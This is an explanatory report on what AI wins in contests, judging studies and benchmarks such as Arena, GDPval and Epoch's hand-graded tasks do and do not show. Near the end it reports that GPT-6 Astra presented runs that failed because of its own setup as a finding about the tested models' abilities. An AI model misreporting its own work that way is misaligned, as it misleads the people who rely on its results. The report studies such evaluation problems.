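An OpenAI system took part in an online track at the 2025 IOI under the same time and submission limits as the students. It would have ranked sixth against the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*.

A system from the chipmaker NVIDIA went further in August 2026, scoring 535.4 out of 600. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) gives the highest human score as 498.27, by Xu Qiwen of China. NVIDIA's team ran the system during the contest, before the problems were public, and without internet access. The team's report, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describes the run as unofficial and unsupervised, so outsiders have to trust the team's account of the conditions.

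The lead over Xu was also partly luck. When the team later ran a standard version of the system five times on the same problems, its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest score would have placed it just behind Xu, but still well above the gold medal threshold of 361.12.

The organisers of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad certified Google DeepMind's score of 35 points, while three former medallists checked the proofs behind OpenAI's identical score. Ticong reports that the three worked independently, so it is unlikely that they all missed a plain error. The official graders are still better able to apply the mark scheme as they do for students, especially when a proof has a small gap.

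Digital Journal's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that Huawei and RedNote both announced perfect scores of 42 on the 2026 olympiad problems. Seven of the 666 students also scored 42. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) adds that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their solutions by a deadline. RedNote said that the rules forbade human help and that the olympiad's organisers graded the solutions.

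Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, said that he gave the same problems to four other AI models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that all four scored 42. His test was informal, and an inexperienced grader can mistake an incomplete proof for a complete one. If he is right, the IMO can no longer distinguish between the best AI systems, because 42 is the maximum score.

### Attempts and computing power

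A company can run many copies of a model at once and still meet a contest's time limit. The ICPC allows each team one computer, but Google's entry had no equivalent limit. Several agents proposed solutions, ran tests in their own terminals and learned from one another's attempts.

| AI entry | Who checked the result | What is known about attempts and computing power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ICPC 2025 | An official ICPC judge | Two kinds of model wrote candidates; nine submissions on the hardest problem |
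| Google, ICPC 2025 | ICPC confirmed the solutions, not the system | Several agents worked in parallel |
| Sakana AI, AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | AtCoder's normal scoring | 4,773 calls to two models; about $1,300 |
| OpenAI, AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026 | AtCoder, at an exhibition match | Software around the model increased its computing power during the contest |
| NVIDIA, IOI 2026 | NVIDIA's team | Up to 760 processors; 50 submissions per problem |
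| Huawei and RedNote, IMO 2026 | IMO organisers, according to RedNote | Not disclosed in the companies' announcements |

NVIDIA's account is the most detailed. For each problem, the system wrote up to 200 candidate programs, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used the partial scores to write the next batch. In the fifth and last round it wrote up to 1,000, for a total of up to 1,800 per problem. A student has ten hours for six problems, an average of 100 minutes each.

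The extra attempts raise the score substantially. On the 2025 IOI problems, an earlier version of the model averaged 304 points with one attempt at each problem and 502 after five rounds, compared with a gold threshold of 438.3. Before the 2026 contest, the team compressed the model to make it run 3.7 times faster, although this lowered its single-attempt score from 59.4% to 52.8%. The team expected the extra candidates to more than make up for the lower quality of each one.

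An organisation that wants a hard programming problem solved by the evening does not care whether the system wrote one program or 1,800. Sakana AI's four-hour win cost about $1,300, which many businesses could afford. The number of attempts matters more to someone comparing a model's reasoning with a student's.

When an artist enters the best of 900 pictures, a person has made the selection. A system that generates 1,800 candidate programs has to find the good ones itself, within the submission limit, so selection is part of the capability the contest measures. Contest organisers could make results easier to compare by asking every AI entrant to report its cost and publishing scores for one attempt alongside scores for many.

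### Why unpublished problems matter

Past contest problems have a high risk of contamination because the problems, the official explanations and thousands of working solutions are online. As with forecasting backtests, researchers can check for this by comparing a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ends.

Early models did badly in comparisons of old and new problems. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If age made no difference, a split this clean would occur about once in 185,000 times. In 2024 Jain and colleagues built LiveCodeBench to make this comparison routine by continuously collecting new problems and recording when each appeared. They found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did much worse on LeetCode problems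 published after August 2023. OpenAI's models scored about the same from month to month, so the newer problems were probably not much harder.

These findings no longer apply to the strongest models, because current systems also do well on problems written after their training ended. NVIDIA's system, for example, beat the gold threshold by about 64 points on the 2025 IOI, whose problems were already public. On the new 2026 problems, the standard version beat the threshold by about 161 points on average. Memory of published solutions cannot explain the 2026 result, although those runs may have used a better-trained model.

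网易 describes a smaller test on a Codeforces problem that was five days old and newer than the models' training data. Of the 519 people in the original contest, only the winner had solved it, after almost 110 minutes. With a single request each and no internet access, GPT-6.2 Astra produced a program in 12 and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in 15 and a half. However, the contestants had two hours for seven problems, while the models had only this one to solve.

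The testers checked both programs against a slow but reliable method on 10,000 small cases and found no errors. They did not submit the programs to Codeforces, whose hidden tests might have caught one that was too slow on large cases. Claude Opus 5.5 produced no program. It asked to test its idea first, but the testers had switched off its tools. The other two models could run commands, so the test does not show that they are better programmers than Claude.

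Testing a system on old problems can still mislead its developers. Minaiev said that OpenAI's system usually solved every problem from earlier AtCoder contests in under an hour, yet in 2026 it needed hours for problems D and E. Those two were unusually hard, which probably explains most of the difference. But the system may also have been trained on some of the earlier problems, a possibility that only the live contest rules out.

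### Old techniques in new problems

Even an unpublished problem is rarely new in every respect, because setters combine known techniques. Someone who has seen many similar problems will recognise which techniques to try. NVIDIA's team trained its models on 22,000 past problems from two decades of contests, which would take a student 30 years to finish at two a day.

For its smaller model, the team used another AI system to write 1.2 million worked solutions. Training on these raised the model's average score on the 2025 IOI, with one attempt per problem, from 130 points to 280. The team had removed the IOI problems and any duplicates from the training set, so the model improved by learning methods that carry over between contest problems rather than by copying answers.

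That is ordinary preparation, not contamination, and students prepare the same way. But the gain is evidence only of skill at the kinds of problem that contests set, and NVIDIA's team warns that its findings may not apply outside competitive programming. Setters could test for wider skill by including a few problems that fit no familiar type. Sakana AI's win is some evidence that AI can handle such problems, since its agent went beyond the methods the setters had in mind.

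### What contest problems leave out

A contest problem has an exact statement, a solution that can be written in a few hours, and a test that determines whether the program works. Professional programmers often have none of these. A client may not know what they want, the new code may have to fit into a large system that other people wrote, and a bad design may cause no trouble for years.

Lin and Cheng argue that ICPC requires the same skills as designing drugs or microchips, such as planning a solution in several steps and carrying it out without mistakes. There is some overlap, but a contestant knows that a solution exists and can be found in the time allowed, while a drug designer may spend years on an approach that cannot work.

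One reply is that AI systems no longer work only on problems with known answers. Palazzolo reports in *How OpenAI Beat Math* that OpenAI released 722 research papers in one day in October 2026, with AI-created solutions to problems across mathematics. These problems had no existing mark scheme. Sakana AI likewise points to evaluations by METR, an independent research group, in which the latest models are beginning to do well on tasks that take people several hours.

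Some contests have also moved closer to ordinary engineering. In ISUCON, a Japanese contest, teams have eight hours to make a realistic web service run as fast as possible, with no limit on AI use. whywaita (2026), in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, explains that the setters used to leave out complications they thought nobody could handle in the time. For 2026 they included many of these, such as five servers with different roles and delays between three regions of the world, because they expected AI tools to help teams handle them.

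The replies answer part of the objection, since agents can clearly handle problems without known solutions and software with many interacting parts. But mathematicians can check a proof, and ISUCON gives each team a numerical score. Neither assessment tests whether a system can work out what a client needs or whether its code will still be easy to change in five years, and no automatic test can settle those questions.

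## Studies of the judges: reliability, expertise and expectations

A panel of people may score the same entry differently a second time, whereas a computer that reruns a contestant's program on the same test cases will normally award the same points. If a different panel would have chosen a different winner, an AI win is weaker evidence of the entry's quality. Most contests judge each entry only once, so their results cannot show how often a second judging would change the result. Several studies of contests between humans have measured this by giving judges the same entry more than once or giving the same entries to separate panels.

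### Wine from the same bottle

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested 65 to 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four tasted 30 wines, including three samples poured from one bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges tended to be more consistent about the wines they disliked.

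Experienced judges were not always consistent. *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* proposes a test that judges pass by giving similar scores to identical wines. Few judges at a major competition passed, and many who failed had long careers in the wine industry.

These figures may not apply to art or fiction, because tasting 30 wines can dull the palate, while a reader can go back to a story. The method is also hard to apply there, since a judge would recognise a story on reading it again.

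### Two committees for the same papers

The organisers of NeurIPS, the AI conference, avoided this problem by giving the same papers to two separate committees. In 2014 they did this with 170 of the 1,678 submissions, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with a random tenth of a much larger pool, without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports both sets of results.

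| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed about acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The committees agreed with each other more than a lottery would have, since random selection in 2021 would have rejected about 77% of the papers the other committee accepted. But about half of the accepted papers got in partly because of which committee read them.

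The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 they could recommend the best papers for a talk or a special mention. This is the closest parallel to a prize, because only about 3% of papers received the honour. One committee chose 29 of the 882 papers and the other chose 25, but they had only three in common, when chance alone would produce about one. Of these 54 choices, 26 were papers that the other committee wanted to reject. The committees also reached opposite decisions on 24 papers where each was unanimous.

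A prize jury may be more consistent than the NeurIPS reviewers were. Its members usually all read the same shortlist and can compare the entries directly, whereas each NeurIPS paper went to a different handful of reviewers. But reviewers can check a paper for errors, which a jury can't do in the same way with a poem.

### The order of performance

Some errors affect a whole panel at once. The Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels, one of the leading contests for classical musicians, attracts about 40 violinists or 85 pianists each time, according to *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* (Flôres and Ginsburgh, 1996). They play in an order drawn at random, so over many competitions the order should make no difference to the results.

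The order in which musicians play affects their competition results. *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions* (Glejser and Heyndels, 2001) found that musicians who played later generally did better. *Expert opinion and compensation* (Ginsburgh and van Ours) also found a link between order and results in data from 11 consecutive piano competitions. The order, which was set by a draw, was also related to the pianists' later success, which suggests that a good result helps a career even when it is partly luck. A winner's later fame is therefore poor evidence that the jury chose correctly.

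*Nominees, winners, and losers* (Ginsburgh and Weyers, 2013) argues from examples in film, literature and music that winners often turn out to be no better than the other nominees. It suggests choosing about five candidates and rewarding them equally, without ranking them.

### A score as quality plus noise

A simple model shows how much such inconsistency matters:

score = quality + noise

Quality here means the average score an entry would get from everyone who might have judged it. Noise is the difference between that average and a particular judge's score, whether it comes from mood, tiredness or personal taste.

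Suppose the quality of the entries has a standard deviation of 1, and one judge's noise has a standard deviation of 1.5. If three judges score independently, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of 1.5/√3, or about 0.87, and the average scores of two such panels would correlate at about 0.57. The assumed noise is realistic for at least one group of experts, since the two committees' initial scores at NeurIPS in 2021, where nearly every paper had at least three reviewers, had a correlation of 0.575.

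Now take two entries, one of which is better by a gap g. With n judges, the chance that the better entry gets the higher average score is

Φ( g√n / (1.5 × √2) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. With one judge and a gap of 1, this is Φ(0.47), or 68%. The table gives the chance for other gaps and panels.

| Number of judges | Better by 1 standard deviation | Better by 0.5 | Better by 0.25 |
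|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 59% | 55% |
| 3 | 79% | 66% | 58% |
| 5 | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| 10 | 93% | 77% | 65% |
| 30 | 99.5% | 90% | 74% |

Adding judges reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many. Small gaps in quality matter most in a large contest, where several strong entries are usually close together. With 100 entries and three judges, the winner's quality would average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, a level that about three entries in 100 reach, while the best entry's would average 2.5.

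Averaging removes only the noise that differs between judges. If all the jurors hear the same pianist first, a larger jury does not correct for the effect of playing order. Suppose that part of each judge's noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5, is common to the whole panel. Ten judges are then only as reliable as five fully independent ones, and no panel, however large, is more reliable than nine independent judges. A writing prize, unlike a live music contest, can reduce this problem by giving each judge the entries in a different random order, so that the effects of order partly cancel out.

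Noise in the judging also affects what an AI win means. In the earlier example, where AI stories matched human ones on average but varied less, an AI story was about 1/200 as likely as a human story to win a one-in-a-thousand prize if the judges made no errors. With the noise of a three-judge panel, it would be about 1/8 as likely. An unreliable jury therefore makes AI and human entries look more alike than they are, and gives a competent but unexceptional system a better chance of an occasional win.

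The model treats all disagreement as noise, but some of it reflects lasting differences in taste. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, MFA-trained writers and general readers preferred different texts. Adding more general readers to a panel would therefore give a more precise measure of general readers' taste, but it would not bring the result closer to the writers' verdict.

### How well people recognise AI work

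In most tests, people detect AI-written text little better than chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether self-descriptions were written by a person or by AI, and were right 50–52% of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy on text from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, only to about 55%. Professional knowledge of the subject doesn't help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study of 63 university lecturers who correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

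*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) concludes from 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people that readers cannot reliably tell AI news from human news. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because about 98% of the texts in the study's collection were AI-written. If participants saw the two kinds in that proportion, only about 46 judgements concerned human texts, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell them apart.

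A score below 50% can also hide some ability to tell AI work from human work. Porter and Machery's readers were right about 46.6% of poems, and the journalist Max Read points out in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that they must have noticed some difference to do worse than chance. They could partly separate the two kinds of poem but mixed up which was which, so reversing every answer would have made them right 53.4% of the time.

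Results for pictures depend heavily on which pictures the researchers choose. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) used 120 deliberately difficult images, and the 165 participants were right 54% of the time. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged real photographs and portraits from two leading image generators of mid-2025. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that they recognised about 85% of each kind and that the best AI models now do better.

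### Readers who use AI every day

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that these frequent users do much better. They took 150 articles from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic, and had AI models write a counterpart to each with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. Readers saw the articles in random order, without knowing that they came in pairs. For each article, they judged whether a human or an AI had written it, rated their confidence and explained their answer in writing. They received $2 per article and no feedback.

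Five freelancers judged the first 60 articles. Four of them rarely or never used AI for writing, and they labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI but also 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Yet their confidence averaged 4 out of 5. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, labelled almost every article correctly. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth judge's, who did about as well as that judge.

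These five frequent users then judged all 300 articles, in five rounds meant to get harder. For the last round, the researchers paid them to list the clues they relied on, then told OpenAI's o1-pro model to avoid those clues.

| AI articles in each round of 60 | AI articles that the five readers' majority vote caught | Range for individual readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87–97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80–100% |
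| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 87–100% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 17–100% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid the clues | 100% | 0–100% |

The majority vote misjudged one of the 300 articles and never mistook a human article for AI. Individual readers were less reliable. One took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and so missed 25 of the 30 ordinary o1-pro articles and all 30 in the last round. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude round. On average, readers caught 87% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 6% of the human ones. If 1% of a prize's entries were AI-written, about six in seven of the entries flagged by a reader with these average rates would be human-written.

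The experienced readers most often cited vocabulary (53% of explanations) and sentence structure (36%) to explain their verdicts. They knew which words AI overuses, whereas the inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word. The experienced readers also noticed different things from one another. Only one noticed the names, although 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles included an Emily or a Sarah. This variety helps to explain why the group did better than its individual members.

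The study shows that such readers exist but not how common they are, because it tested only nine people and chose four of them because they resembled one who had done well. It also used short journalism from 2024 models. Readers who know those models' habits may do worse with AI prose from late 2026, or they may have learned the newer models' habits through daily use.

AI models have become much better at telling AI writing from human writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones, about as good as Pangram's detector. They describe Granta as "just a few months early" in asking Claude about its disputed story.

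The same models can also threaten the other kind of blindness, hiding a human author's name. Given one text at a time, Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. Claude Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 92% of stories by writers it rated as very familiar, but none of the 91 by writers it did not know. A juror could therefore use a model to identify a well-known novelist in an anonymous contest, but not yet a newcomer.

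### Judging quality and spotting AI are different skills

The best readers in Russell and colleagues' study knew how chatbots write. The three literature scholars at UCSB understood how stories work, but all three were certain that AI had played a large part in a story a student had written alone. Nikon's microscopy panel likewise missed faults that a specialist in cilia noticed.

Chen and colleagues report that in Scott Alexander's picture test, people who considered themselves art experts identified 66.9% of the pictures correctly, compared with 59.0% for those with no familiarity with art. Expertise helped a little, but it did not weaken the tendency to think a favourite picture was human-made. Respondents who disliked AI art were no worse at the task overall, but when their own favourite was AI-made, they recognised this only 20% of the time, compared with 44% for those most positive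 about AI art.

The skills of spotting AI writing and judging fiction overlap a little, since Russell and colleagues' readers mentioned originality in 24% of their explanations. But a person may be good at one and poor at the other. An organiser who needs both skills should look for them separately, and wait until the jury has voted before telling it which entries the AI spotters suspect.

### What a label does to the verdict

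Researchers test whether believing that AI made a work changes how people rate it by showing them identical works with different labels. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 such experiments with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. ChatGPT had written all the texts, but some participants were told that a person had. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that revealing the AI's role lowered ratings by 6.2% on average. Presenting the work as a collaboration between a person and AI did not reliably reduce this drop.

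The effect of the AI label varied between experiments. The researchers' *Online Appendix* describes one with 2,755 participants in which the label lowered enjoyment but had no clear effect on ratings of creativity or quality. In another, the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about people.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no statistically significant penalty for an AI label when 254 people each read one of two very short stories by Claude. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers gave the stories an average of 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no author line. This is consistent with the larger study, since a 6.2% penalty would be about 0.3 points here and the measured difference of 0.2 points is uncertain by about 0.4 either way. The labels had a much clearer effect on how long readers thought the story had taken to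 write, typically about 148 minutes for a human and six for AI.

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) combined the results of many experiments on pictures. The bias against AI art was small for emotional response and liking (94 measurements from 27 studies) and moderate for meaning, which includes judgements of skill and creativity (49 measurements from 26 studies). It also had a small effect on how people perceived basic features such as colour. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the bias was weaker among younger people, and weaker in laboratories and galleries than online. De Rooij told Dolan that many of the experiments presented AI as an independent artist, which may provoke a stronger reaction than presenting it the way artists really use it.

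The penalty may also be fading. *Descriptive Statistics*, the published analysis behind a wider review of how consumers respond to AI labels, covers 440 measurements from 72 articles, mostly outside the arts. The average penalty was 0.21 standard deviations overall, but 0.12 from 2020 onwards.

Even a small penalty can change who wins a prize. If an AI label lowers an entry's score by a fifth of a standard deviation, an entry that would have had a 1% chance of reaching the top 1% has a chance of about 0.6%. In a contest that reveals which entries are AI-made, AI could therefore win rarely even if its entries are as good as the others. Blind judging prevents this as long as the judges don't suspect which entries are AI-made.

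Concealing authorship matters more when the judges are AI models. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, swapping the correct labels raised GPT-4's share of the choices by 13.7 percentage points among people and by 34.3 points among 13 AI models that judged the same passages.

### Whether authorship should count

Some critics would object that blind judging removes part of what art and literature are. Haverals and Martin describe a long tradition in literary studies that holds that readers interpret a text partly through their beliefs about who wrote it and why. They also cite an experiment in which people found the same metaphors more meaningful, and interpreted them more richly, when they thought a famous poet had written them rather than a computer program. On this view, a poem about grief by someone who has grieved is a different achievement from the same words generated on request, and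 a judge who knows which one they are reading is better informed, not biased. Other theorists disagree, including Roland Barthes, who argued in "The Death of the Author" that the author should not control what a text means.

The evidence about effort gives the objection some support. In one of Raj, Berg and Seamans's experiments, the AI label no longer lowered ratings once the researchers adjusted for how much effort readers thought the work had taken. Readers may assume more effort because they like a story, so this does not prove that beliefs about effort caused the penalty. But if a prize is meant to honour effort and skill, the difference between six minutes and two and a half hours is relevant.

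The right view depends on what the verdict is for. Testing whether an AI system can write a story that readers admire requires a blind verdict, because any credit or penalty for the author's identity would distort the result. The organisers of a prize that honours a writer's achievement have good reason to consider authorship, but they can do so after a blind vote, and they would need to check the entrant's claim to have written the work.

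## How contest results compare with benchmark scores

A prize jury may consider effort and authorship, but a benchmark score depends only on how many tasks a system gets right.

| Criterion | Contests | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Organisers set new ones each time | Tasks usually stay the same for months or years |
| Sample size | Often 5 to 12 problems, or one entry per person | Often hundreds or thousands of tasks |
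| Repeatability | The live event happens once | Developers can rerun the test as often as they like |
| Cost | High each time, for new problems and often for judges | High at first, then low if software does the marking |
| Human baseline | Built in, but the people chose to enter or had to qualify | Often missing or poorly described |
| Resistance to contamination | High if the system competes before solutions circulate | Falls once the tasks are online |
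| Closeness to real use | Real rivals and deadlines, but artificial tasks in many contests | Mostly short tasks with answers that software can check |

Some tests combine features of both. ForecastBench, for example, is a benchmark that keeps adding new questions.

The cost of a test depends largely on who marks it. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on an index of coding tasks for $7.09 per task, so 1,000 such tasks would cost about $7,000. Three judges who spent 15 minutes on each of 1,000 short stories would need a combined 750 hours, and they would need as long again for each new set of stories. This is one reason benchmarks rarely rely on human readers.

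### Precision

Suppose a system solves half the tasks it attempts. The 95% margin of error on its success rate is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

where n is the number of tasks. With 1,000 tasks, the margin is about 3 percentage points. With 12, the number of problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, it is about 28 points, so the system's true success rate could be anywhere from 22% to 78%. Even a perfect score on 12 problems leaves some doubt. A system that solves 78% of such problems in the long run would solve all 12 about one time in 20.

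The formula treats the tasks as a random sample of the work that matters. Adding tasks does not help if the answer key is wrong or the questions have leaked into training data. In October 2026, Epoch AI's staff judged one benchmark sound and three flawed, and had too little information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A dozen sound new problems can therefore be better evidence than 1,000 leaked ones, although they cannot distinguish two systems of similar strength.

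### Ranking chatbots by public vote

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by blind public votes. Anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site combines the new tasks of a contest with the large sample of a benchmark, because voters write new requests every day and have cast millions of votes.

Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that mostly faced weak rivals. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks sports teams and players of online games. Each AI model has a rating, and the chance that voters prefer model A to model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

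chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time. Software finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable.

The formula can compare models that have never met. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, it predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time. But the prediction can be wrong when models have different strengths. If A is better at programming and C is better at poetry, their ranking depends on how many voters ask for poems.

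Voters cannot always check an answer, so they may reward one that merely looks thorough. Surge AI gives the example of a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that answered "what time is it?" with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis. Surge AI examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That would be slightly worse than chance if every vote had been between a right and a wrong answer, but many pairs of answers are so close that reasonable people would disagree. Surge AI also has a reason to criticise free human judgements of AI output, because it sells them.

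A version of Meta's Maverick model took second place on the leaderboard in April 2025. This puzzled users, because the model available to them did not seem that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* explains that Meta had apparently entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

Statisticians can correct for some of the effect of style on votes by adding the differences between two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases to the rating formula. The formula then estimates how much those features affect votes on their own, and the ratings exclude that estimated effect. The Arena has offered such a correction, called style control, since 2024. It may overcorrect, because longer answers sometimes win by giving more useful information.

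### The Leaderboard Illusion and the operators' reply

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies had an unfair advantage on the Arena. They examined data on two million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, so they have an interest in the outcome.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about Chatbot Arena, mainly objects that companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. It counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Entering the best of 900 pictures in an art prize has the same selection effect. Because every score contains some luck, the highest of 27 will usually overstate how good the model is, even if all the versions are equally good.

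Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. When they entered two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The operators, now called Arena, replied that the two identical models had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. They were right, since a gap of at least 17 points would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. But choosing the highest score turns this noise into an advantage, so the reply does not resolve the complaint. With margins of error as wide as those in the experiment, the top score among 27 identical models would be about 21 points too high on average.

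The operators' stronger point is that the advantage shrinks after release, as new votes come in. They calculate that a company that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points once the chosen model has 3,000 votes, and that the gain then falls towards zero. A model with an 11-point lead would win only 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal rival, though the lead could still move it up a few places where ratings are close.

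Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage and got much larger numbers. Their paper gives two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20. Arena objects that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. The figures support this objection, because if quality follows a bell curve, the first requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions and the second only about 27. Some of any gain would also be real, since a company that tests several versions can release the one people like best.

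The second complaint was about data, because companies see the requests that voters send to their models and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Arena replied that open models' true share was 40.9%, not 8.8%. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the paper's figure of just under 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% gives 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

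Training on Arena data may help a company considerably. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. This fits a warning in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment cannot show how many more human votes the model would have won.

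Arena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many versions as its capacity allowed. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the problem of choosing the best of many versions. In its longer reply, Arena addressed this by promising to mark a score as provisional until the released model had 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. This would remove most of the luck from the score, but unlike Singh and colleagues' proposal to publish every score, it would not reveal how many versions had failed.

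### Professional work in blind comparisons

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, uses judges who work in the occupation being tested instead of anonymous voters (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. The tasks call for files such as documents, slides and spreadsheets. Other professionals compare an AI's file with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

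In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or drawing 47% of its comparisons, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5, according to CoinGeek. In OpenAI's updated results, the top model's rate was roughly 74%.

These percentages count draws as well as wins, so if there are any draws, AI and human work that are equally good each score above 50%. For example, if a fifth of comparisons are draws and the rest split evenly, each side scores 60%. A model that scores 74% loses 26% of comparisons, so it wins more often than it loses if fewer than 48% are draws. On the 220 published tasks, a score of 74% has a margin of error of about six points.

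Artificial Analysis runs the same tasks on new models with an AI judge and gives ratings instead of percentages. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with a rating of 1,890. These ratings rank models against one another, so they do not show how close any model is to a professional. In September the company found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. This difference is more relevant to speed and cost than to quality.

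GDPval is closer to real work than most contests or benchmarks, but it leaves out much of the work that comes before and after a task. Employees often have to find out what a client needs, and then revise their work after a colleague objects. In GDPval, the expert who wrote the task has already decided what the client needs and put it into the instructions.

The choice of occupations also affects the result. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing industries by their share of the economy is a mistake because AI's effects are uneven. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and biology. It leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall in November 2026, despite poor results in software engineering.

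### Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks

Epoch AI got a different order that month when it graded six models by hand on real tasks from its own work. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. No model met Epoch's standard for staff on any task, but two Claude models met its standard for contractors on a data centre analysis.

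*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a first round, in October, in which models were graded on tasks that included designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Each task had a rubric listing what Epoch would expect from an employee, and a model's score was the share of the list that its work satisfied. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

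A model can score 65% and still produce something Epoch would reject, because the remaining points may be the ones that matter most. It can earn rubric points for an experiment's code, chart and tidy write-up even when the main finding is false. For instance, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that allowed the tested models too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra then reported these failures as a finding about the models' abilities.

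Hong and colleagues removed one basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. This makes it less striking that no model passed any of the remaining tasks.

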